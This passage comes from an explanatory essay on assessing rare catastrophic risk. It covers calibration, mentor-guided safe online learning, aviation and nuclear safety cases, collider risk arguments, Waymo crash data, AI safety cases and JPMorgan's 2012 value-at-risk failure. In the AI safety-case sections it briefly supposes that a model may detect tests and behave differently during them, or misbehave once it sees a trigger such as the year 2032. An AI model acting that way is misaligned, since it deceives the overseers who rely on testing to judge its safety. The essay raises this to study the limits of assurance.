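*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof using a game in which Nature tries to make the forecaster badly calibrated. If Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including the odds behind any random choices, the forecaster could calculate the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest percentage point. These forecasts would be well calibrated in the long run. This hypothetical case is the only part of the proof that uses true probabilities. The minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster can do equally well by committing first to a suitable randomised strategy,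 which works against every sequence.

Foster and Vohra's original method keeps the total calibration error over T days below a constant times T^(2/3). This error is the sum, over all forecast values, of the gap between the predicted and actual number of rainy days. For a million days, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the days. Mathematicians are still working on the exponent, most recently in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026).

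### What a calibrated record proves

Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about what produces the events, though bad calibration is still evidence against them. If it rains every second day, someone who always forecasts 50% is perfectly calibrated. Someone who forecasts 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one is not, but their forecasts are far more useful. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better), is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.01 for the second. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by this score because it measures both calibration and how well the forecasts separate different kinds of days.

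Neither calibration error nor the Brier score is much help with rare catastrophes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a simple rule that forecasts 0% on the first day and then repeats the previous day's outcome. Over any period, the sum of its forecasts is within one of the number of events. Suppose a system runs for 10,000 days and causes a catastrophe on day 5,000. The rule forecasts 0% for that day and 100% for the next. Its forecasts add up to one catastrophe, and its total calibration error is only 2 over the 10,000 days. Always forecasting 0% would lower that error to 1 and give a Brier score of 0.0001. Always forecasting the true frequency of one in 10,000 would lower the Brier score by only one part in 10,000.

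Perdomo and Recht describe such probabilities as bookkeeping. The rule corrects past errors, and its guarantee holds whether or not the future resembles the past.

Stricter tests have the same weakness. Foster and Vohra's survey describes Alvaro Sandroni's proof that if a test reaches a verdict in finite time and very probably passes anyone who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the events also has a strategy for passing it. Some tests avoid this. One compares two forecasters and, if one of them knows the true probabilities, can identify which. Another treats the outcomes as a number followed by its factors, so an ignorant forecaster can pass only by being able to factor large numbers, a problem hard enough that RSA-2048 relies on it for security.

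Sandroni's forecaster has to know the test and aim to pass it. A calibrated record is therefore better evidence if nobody designed or trained the forecaster to pass that test.

### When one loss is fatal

A regret of 152 units over 10,000 rounds is tolerable if a unit is a cent or a slow web page, but the bound is useless if a unit is a catastrophe. With 100 advisers, the bound is already 1.5 units after one round, when the learner can lose at most 1. So it never rules out a catastrophe, even if the best adviser never causes one.

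*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) points out that no algorithm can improve on the √(T ln N) rate in the worst case, so a better algorithm wouldn't solve this. If the learner knows that one adviser is perfect, it can follow the majority of the advisers that haven't yet made a mistake. Each of its own mistakes then eliminates at least half of them, so with 100 advisers it makes at most six, which is still too many if one mistake can be catastrophic. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) modifies Hedge so that its regret against one chosen safe strategy stays nearly constant as the rounds go on, but that regret can still include a catastrophe.

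Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore changed the objective. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

If a learner survives each round with probability 99.99% and a human mentor with probability 99.9999%, they differ by only about 0.01 percentage points per round. Over 10,000 rounds, however, the learner has a 37% chance of surviving and the mentor 99%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the gap between the two probabilities of surviving all T rounds to approach zero as T grows, whereas ordinary online learning requires only the average regret per round to approach zero.

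The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

Without further assumptions, a learner either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove this with inputs drawn uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. They divide this range into sections, and in each section one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the learner identify the safe action in any other.

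Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and each wrong action carries an average catastrophic risk of one in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 questions gets information about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it chooses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

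The proof works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. It holds even though nearby inputs have similar risks, and even if the learner knows all the inputs in advance.

### The assumptions that restore a guarantee

A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. One version of this condition lets an adversary choose every input but requires a limit on how many mistakes the adversary could force a learner to make. The other allows a wider range of policies but requires that no set of inputs be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. This is the density-ratio limit with K = 1/σ.

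The learner also has to be able to transfer what it learns between similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a on input x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action. The assumption, called local generalization, is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

So using the mentor's answer from a similar case can add only a little risk. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually suit a 3.1 mm spot too. If the danger jumps just above 3 mm, the learner's distance measure must put the two spots far apart.

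The algorithm runs a version of Hedge in which the advisers are possible policies for the mentor. It queries the mentor at random times and uses the answers to update the weights. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every stored case in which the mentor took the action that Hedge selects. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how harmful each one can be.

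Suppose L is one in 1,000 per unit of distance and the learner acts alone only within a thousandth of a unit of a suitable stored case. Each mistake then adds at most one in a million to the risk, so 1,000 mistakes add at most 0.1%. The algorithm never estimates a probability of catastrophe, and a single run satisfies the bound for every payoff function that fits the assumptions.

### How often the learner has to ask

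If n numbers describe each input, the learner asks about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its added risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)). The share of rounds in which it asks a question approaches zero, but very slowly when n is large.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of questions to about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), but with a bound on added risk that falls slightly more slowly. For a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give the following shares of rounds with a question.

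| Numbers describing each input | Plaut, Zhu and Russell | Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

With 1,000 numbers per input, halving the share in the newer method would take more than 10^602 times as many rounds, because covering a space with so many dimensions requires so many stored cases. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest starting with a collection of the mentor's past decisions, which could greatly reduce the number of questions.

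### Irreversible actions and learning without a mentor

The newer work also covers environments where actions can have permanent effects. Ordinary regret can hide the damage they do, because it compares the learner with a rival on the same sequence of situations. After a car crash, for example, it would measure the learner only against how well someone else could drive the damaged car. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues instead compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same situation and then faces the results of their own actions.

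The paper proves that the reward lost over T rounds is at most T + 1 times the bound on total added risk, provided that rewards also carry over between similar situations. If the total added risk is at most 0.1% over 10,000 rounds, the learner loses at most about ten rounds' worth of reward. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Among other things, the algorithm has to measure distances perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem.

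*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor and can either follow an existing policy, with no limit on the possible loss, or do nothing, which is always safe. The learner's average regret approaches zero if the policy works on familiar inputs, its reward changes gradually with distance from them, and the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. But a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss, and if every input is far from familiar ones, the learner cannot safely find out whether acting would be worthwhile.

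Other approaches still rely on meaningful beliefs. An earlier forum post, *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, assumed that the learner's beliefs about risk contained a grain of truth. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when it is too uncertain under its Bayesian prior over possible worlds. The agent's own policy very probably won't trigger any given simple event before a mentor has.

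### Where the probabilities went

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's learner works without such beliefs, and even without the value of L. But anyone who wants to know how safe the learner is needs that value. If L were 1 instead of one in 1,000, the learner would behave the same way, but each mistake could add a risk of one in 1,000, and the bound for 1,000 mistakes would rise from 0.1% to 100%.

L limits how much the true probability of catastrophe can change between similar situations, so assuming such a limit is a claim about real probabilities. Assuming that the mentor is safe is also a claim about real probabilities. A mentor with a one in 100,000 risk per decision has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in 10,000 decisions, and a learner that matches the mentor has the same risk. Hedge's weights can be meaningless because the bound on catastrophe relies on these two assumptions instead.

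## Safety cases for aircraft, nuclear plants and AI systems

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's learner is only as safe as its mentor, and no mentor has a record long enough to show a catastrophe rate below one in a billion. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have had a similar problem for decades, because they have to approve or reject systems whose required failure rates are too low to measure. Applicants use a safety case to try to persuade them that a system is safe enough.

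### One in a billion per flight hour

US rules require every catastrophic failure condition on an airliner to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophe here means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, a far smaller harm than ARC means by the word. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. For failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is one in 10 million.

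The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that system failures caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all system failures together to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

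1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The number is a budget that regulators derived from an accident record, a rough estimate and a convenient round figure. They have kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that it isn't absurdly strict. At that rate, one critical system has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

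The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience suggests that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, it also prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Some of the analysis avoids frequencies. If a manufacturer designs an aircraft to land in thick fog, its engineers usually have to give fog a probability of 1 instead of estimating how often pilots will meet it. This worst-case reasoning makes the deployment distribution unnecessary, but only for conditions that somebody has listed. The FAA couldn't define suitable scenarios for emergency evacuation equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

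### 4.6 billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of one in a billion per hour. To be 99% confident that the rate is no higher than this, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a worse system would have less than a 1% chance of completing it:

e^(−t/1,000,000,000) = 0.01, so t ≈ 4.6 billion hours.

That is about 525,000 years for one copy of the system, or 525 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

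Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a slightly different requirement, at most a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait 1.1 million years on average to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten.

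Faster testing helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently in normal use. For a system that receives one input a month, testers could run the required number of inputs in 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer already receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing will run for another s hours with probability

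t/(t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds that the system will run for another 1,000 hours without failing, and odds of about one in a million that it will do so for another billion. Anyone much more confident than this must have been confident before the test began.

### Shortcuts that need the same evidence

One way software engineers have tried to learn more from a short test is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six programs. For one program, the extrapolation implied that reaching the target failure rate would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini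 cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another way to reduce failures is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. This calculation relies on the presumption of independence that ARC uses in its estimates, and testing can't establish independence at these rates.

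If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, we should expect about three joint failures in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were one in 10 million hours, more than 300 times higher, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being difficult for everybody.

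A developer might also point to a good record with earlier products. If all n earlier products built with the same method met their targets, an observer who started out ignorant should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next one meeting its target. After 20 successes, that leaves a 4.5% chance that the new product misses its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted measure of resemblance.

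### Assurance levels in place of probabilities

Aviation regulators don't ask for a failure probability for software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, each program has an assurance level from A to E that depends on how much harm its failure could do. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, requires the most reviewing, testing and independent checking. The level describes the work developers have done, and regulators don't convert it into a number of failures per hour.

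*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports the standard committee's explanation that existing methods for predicting reliability from development data "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". An earlier version of the standard, from 1985, gave almost the same reason.

There is a good case for this refusal. If regulators demanded a calculation showing a probability of one in a billion, manufacturers would produce one, and it might obscure more about the risk than it showed. The required checks do find errors. The FAA also has decades of service experience with aircraft whose engineers combined numerical targets, fail-safe design and judgement.

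Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, suggests how the checks might acquire a probabilistic meaning. He builds on Littlewood's idea that a program may be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no faults at all. Verification is then evidence for perfection, and

chance of failure = chance of imperfection × chance that an imperfect program fails.

If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a program is imperfect, and an imperfect program would fail on one demand in 10,000, the overall chance of failure is one in 10 million per demand. But the one in 1,000 figure is a credence, which someone has to justify.

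The case against assurance levels begins with a conundrum that Rushby describes in *What Is Software Assurance?*, which is that developers respond to numerical targets with verification work. Littlewood and Strigini object that if an aircraft's risk analysis requires a failure rate of one in a billion, the requirement has to cover every cause of failure, including software mistakes. In their view, regulators require a very low probability, recognise that nobody can demonstrate it, and then accept a different and insufficient kind of evidence. *Design for validation* reports that when Britain certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, its head of avionics certification admitted that the regulator couldn't fully verify that software.

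Ashmore (2014) also objects, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, that reliability can be measured for some software, and that developers who merely follow a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce the risk.

Both sides have a point, because people want a probability to set a target and to bound the risk, and the levels do only the first. A Level A program is probably safer than it would have been at Level C, but nobody has shown how much safer, and a level can't bound the risk without that.

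### Asking less of the software

Nuclear engineers have often dealt with the problem by requiring less of the software. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, British guidelines didn't let engineers assume in a safety case that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however carefully its developers had worked. Other safety systems had to provide the rest of the protection.

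*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's main protection system, which ran on software, was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for a second, simpler protection system built in hardware. The regulators accepted the revised figure.

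A failure rate of one in 1,000 demands is testable, because about 4,600 representative demands without a failure are enough to establish it with 99% confidence. Later tests of the Sizewell software supported the claim with high confidence. The plant's safety still depended on the software and the hardware system not failing together too often, but a simple hardware system shares fewer weaknesses with a computer program than a second program would.

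### The worst prior that fits what an expert believes

The Sizewell review left open how a safety case should treat the remaining 1% of doubt when an expert is 99% confident in a failure rate. Bishop and colleagues had seen engineers reason roughly that if they were 99% confident the failure probability was below one in 100,000, they could safely treat it as certain to be below one in 1,000.

An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, a credence for every possible failure rate, which few experts can honestly give. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only the beliefs they can defend, and the analyst finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that makes the system look worst.

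Let P be the unknown probability that the system fails on a random demand. Suppose the expert will say only that P is at most y, with doubt x. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of P under the expert's prior. To make this average as large as possible, the analyst puts all the probability 1 − x at the top of its permitted range, at P = y, and all the doubt x at P = 1. The result is

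(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

If an expert is 99% confident that a system's chance of failure is at most one in a billion, the highest failure chance compatible with that statement is 1.0000001%. Almost all of it comes from the expert's 1% doubt, so improving the bound to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. The engineers' rule of thumb also fails, because 99% confidence in a bound of one in 100,000 only supports claiming a failure chance of about 1%. To justify a claim of one in 1,000 from a bound of one in 10,000, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in the bound.

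### How testing reduces the doubt

The formula is pessimistic because it allows for a system that fails every time. A single successful test rules out such a system. Bishop and colleagues worked out the worst prior after n demands without a failure, which again puts all its probability on two values. One value is still y, and the other moves down towards y as n grows. For an expert who claims a failure probability of at most 0.05%, the highest possible failure chance falls quickly as n grows.

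| Failure-free demands | With 10% doubt | With 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

After many tests, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in n demands more often than the expert claimed. Such a system is bad enough to matter but still has about a 37% chance, compared with one that meets the claim, of getting through the tests. For small x, the bound is therefore roughly

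y + x/(2.72 × n).

If an expert has 1% doubt about a claim of one in a billion, about 3.7 million failure-free demands would bring the bound down to two in a billion, whereas the classical calculation requires billions of tests. Fewer tests are needed mostly because the expert is already 99% confident in one in a billion, and that confidence has to come from somewhere other than these tests.

The tests also have to resemble real use, and the testers have to notice every failure. The 1% doubt might be that the model will misbehave once it detects that the year is 2032. If no test contains a convincing sign of that year, 3.7 million successful tests leave the doubt at 1%.

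In this version the bound can never fall below y, however long the program runs without failing. It can if the expert also gives some probability that the program has no faults. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that it has none and 99% confident that its failure probability is at most 0.05%. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the bound is about one in 31,000, compared with about one in 2,000 if the expert had no confidence that the program was free of faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could defend the belief that a simple, formally verified program has no faults more easily than a precise opinion about tiny failure rates.

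They also warn against compounding the bound over many demands. With x at 1%, treating failures as independent would give only a 37% chance of surviving 100 demands. Under the worst prior, the chance is about 99%, because the doubt is about whether the system is much worse than claimed, and the answer is the same at every demand. The chance of failure over m demands is at most x + my, which has the same form as the pessimistic guardrail's limit on total harm.

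Later work allows experts to state other kinds of partial belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the general method, which is to take every prior that agrees with the evidence, update each by Bayes' rule and report the worst result. As the expert specifies more of the prior, the answer approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis. Researchers have also applied the method to self-driving cars, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

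### When the argument may be wrong

The doubt x can also cover mistakes in the safety case itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

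If P(X | not A) is 1, this is x + y − xy again, but Ord and colleagues allow P(X | not A) to be smaller. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would have a one in 1,000 chance if the argument were flawed. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is fairly generous. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and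 the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

If an estimate of one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher, but it can be lower by at most one in a billion. With an estimate further from zero, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

### Particle colliders

Particle colliders are Ord and colleagues' main example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, some people worried that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and stars survive them. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

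The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk calculated in the analysis. The analysis did have a gap. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can observe only a planet that has survived. Their repaired argument puts the risk at no more than one in a trillion per year, but it relies on a complicated model of when planets formed.

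The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against this, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. Black holes this small should evaporate. If they didn't, they should still carry an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced some that became trapped in the Earth or other bodies, which have survived. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

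Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but Mangano mentioned one below 10^(−40) in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The paper objects that the chance of an error in the estimate is far larger than that. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a credence of 10^(−40), even if the calculation behind it is correct.

Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the number of expected deaths society might accept for the sake of the LHC. If the limit were 1,000, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They didn't think anyone had justified such a low figure, and they wanted further analysis before the collider started.

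The method's inputs are guesses too, especially P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if our best argument about the risk fails. The revised figure of one in a million is therefore no better measured than the original figure of one in a billion. But the method identifies what a safety case still has to establish, and using several independent arguments is a sensible way to establish it. If three arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and they failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. However, arguments that use the same physics may well fail together, as separately written programs do.

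The formula doesn't make every action look dangerous. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world, but so might failing to drop it, and without a plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. Ord and colleagues also applied their reasoning to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was wrong and reports should be taken at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would still become about one in 10 million.

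### What Waymo's record can measure

When failures are common enough, engineers can estimate their rate by counting them, as they can with self-driving car crashes. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's own analysis of 271 million miles found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance alone would typically change a count of 185 by only about 7%.

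This is a real-world frequency, and it depends on where the cars drive. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that, in the same Institute study, the crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. A company that extrapolated from the Phoenix figure alone would have greatly overestimated the reduction in San Francisco.

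The crash statistics are good evidence that the cars prevent ordinary injuries, but they show less about rare situations, because 271 million miles may include very few encounters with something as unusual as a flooded underpass. Even if a kind of accident had never happened in those miles, the record would show at 95% confidence only that it happens less than about once in 90 million miles, and only on roads like the ones already driven.

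### AI safety cases and risk thresholds

A safety case for a general-purpose AI model has to start from weaker evidence. The Sizewell engineers could describe the emergencies their software was supposed to handle and test it on realistic examples, but nobody can list the uses people will find for a language model. A model may also detect tests and behave differently during them, so some doubt remains however many it passes.

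LawZero's safety case for Scientist AI doesn't yet give a number, and a number alone wouldn't be enough. Suppose ARC's planned estimator put a model's failure probability at 10^(−12) per query, and ARC were 99% confident that the true value was no more than a thousand times higher. By the formula above, ARC could then claim only that the chance of failure on the next query is at most about 1%. To claim a lower limit, ARC would need to reduce its doubt about the estimator or show that the model would probably be safe even if the estimator were wrong.

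The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for this uncertainty. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of large-scale harms, but they may express the result in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies define acceptable levels of risk and use them to decide which AI capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capabilities, which are easier to measure.

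*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using rough probabilities. It compares AI risk with the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed numbers drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing also has consequences. Many of the probabilities that people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so using them does not mean letting tiny probabilities of enormous harm dictate every decision.

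Rough probability estimates are more convincing as a reason for caution than as a way to certify safety. If experts put the risk of a disaster at 5% and are wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure is between 0.5% and 50%, and any risk in that range warrants action. But a developer can't show that the risk is below one in a million if there is a 1% chance that the estimate is badly wrong.

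A numerical threshold can still help by showing where a safety case is weakest. Suppose a regulator allowed a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe over a model's lifetime, and a developer argued that the risk was negligible, but the argument had a 1% chance of being flawed. The developer would then have to show that the chance of catastrophe would be below 1% even if the argument were flawed. Refining the original estimate wouldn't help with this, but a second safeguard might if it worked for different reasons, as the hardware system did at Sizewell.

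## JPMorgan's value-at-risk limit in 2012

Large banks have worked under numerical limits on estimated risk since the 1990s. The usual measure is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a bank should exceed only with some stated small probability. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $100 million, it should lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how much more the bank loses on those days, so a bank that loses $110 million on its worst days and one that loses $5 billion can both have a VaR of $100 million.

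JPMorgan, the largest US bank, used value-at-risk both as a forecast and as a target. It published the figure for investors and required its managers to keep it below a limit. In 2012 one of its offices exceeded the limit, adopted a new model that halved the figure, and then lost about $6 billion.

### Four days over the limit

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London team also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. One of the traders, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his bets were large enough to move the market. In a March 2013 report, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the net size of the team's credit derivatives portfolio had grown from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011.

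In January 2012 the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their value-at-risk limits for four consecutive days. These limits used a 95% figure, which losses should exceed on one day in twenty. The traders could have sold some of their positions, but the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, instead approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit from $125 million to $140 million. According to JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank raised the limit because it expected a new model to produce a lower figure.

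The new model took effect at the end of January, and the office's value-at-risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. Over the next two months the portfolio tripled to $157 billion, and its losses reached $719 million by the end of March. On 10 April the office estimated that day's loss at $6 million and, ninety minutes later, at $400 million. The second estimate was about six times the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter, which the bank had put at $67 million.

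On 10 May the bank announced losses of about $2 billion and went back to its old value-at-risk model. This raised the average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR*. The losses grew to at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year as the bank reduced its positions.

### A sum in place of an average

The bank's internal task force reported in January 2013 that the man who built the new model had never built a value-at-risk model before and had little help. Staff ran the model by copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. The bank's model reviewers noticed this but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did. They also required only limited testing against past results.

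Kwak (2013), in *The Importance of Excel*, points out an error in one of the spreadsheet's formulas. To measure how much a rate had moved, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the movement is 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The error always halves the measured movement, which for a simple portfolio also halves the value-at-risk.

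The task force did not conclude that this error explained why the figure fell by half, because it didn't know whether the error affected every instrument or when it was introduced. The model also gave some rarely traded contracts the same price from one day to the next, which made them look less volatile than they were.

Kwak argues that if the error had doubled the volatility estimate instead, the office would have had to cut its positions, and its analysts would have searched the model for the cause. Because the error lowered the estimate, it prompted neither response. So even if errors in both directions are equally common and nobody cheats, the ones that go uncorrected will tend to understate the risk. Kwak adds that nobody knows how often this happens or how large the errors are, so a bank can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

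### What the investigations settled about motive

The office was over its limit when it adopted the model, and its staff expected the model to lower its value-at-risk figure. An employee predicted in an internal email that the problems with the limit would then stop. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had made the model's reviewers hurry, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

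Sources disagree about why the office wanted the model. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the office's staff had attacked risk measures and proposed changes to them to get lower results. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick 2019), a Yale case study, also describes the new model as a response to the breaches. The task force gives a more favourable account, in which work on the model began in 2011, before the breaches, because the office's analysts believed that the old model overstated the risk and because new capital rules were coming. A lower figure would also reduce the capital the bank had to hold. Neither the subcommittee nor the task force accuses anyone of deliberately introducing the spreadsheet errors.

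These explanations are compatible. People who sincerely think a model is too pessimistic will look hard for its faults and quickly accept a replacement, especially when the old one keeps them from trading. A limit on a risk number can therefore distort the number even when everyone is honest.

It is also unclear how much the new model contributed to the losses. The old model would have kept the office over its limit, but the office's managers might have raised the limit again. They ignored many other warnings. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. According to Metrick, the head of the office, Ina Drew, stopped the trading on 23 March, after learning that the portfolio had broken a separate limit on losses from widening credit spreads. The case is strong evidence that a risk number can become badly wrong when people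 try to get it below a limit, and weaker evidence that a correct number would have prevented the loss.

### How a limit changes the market

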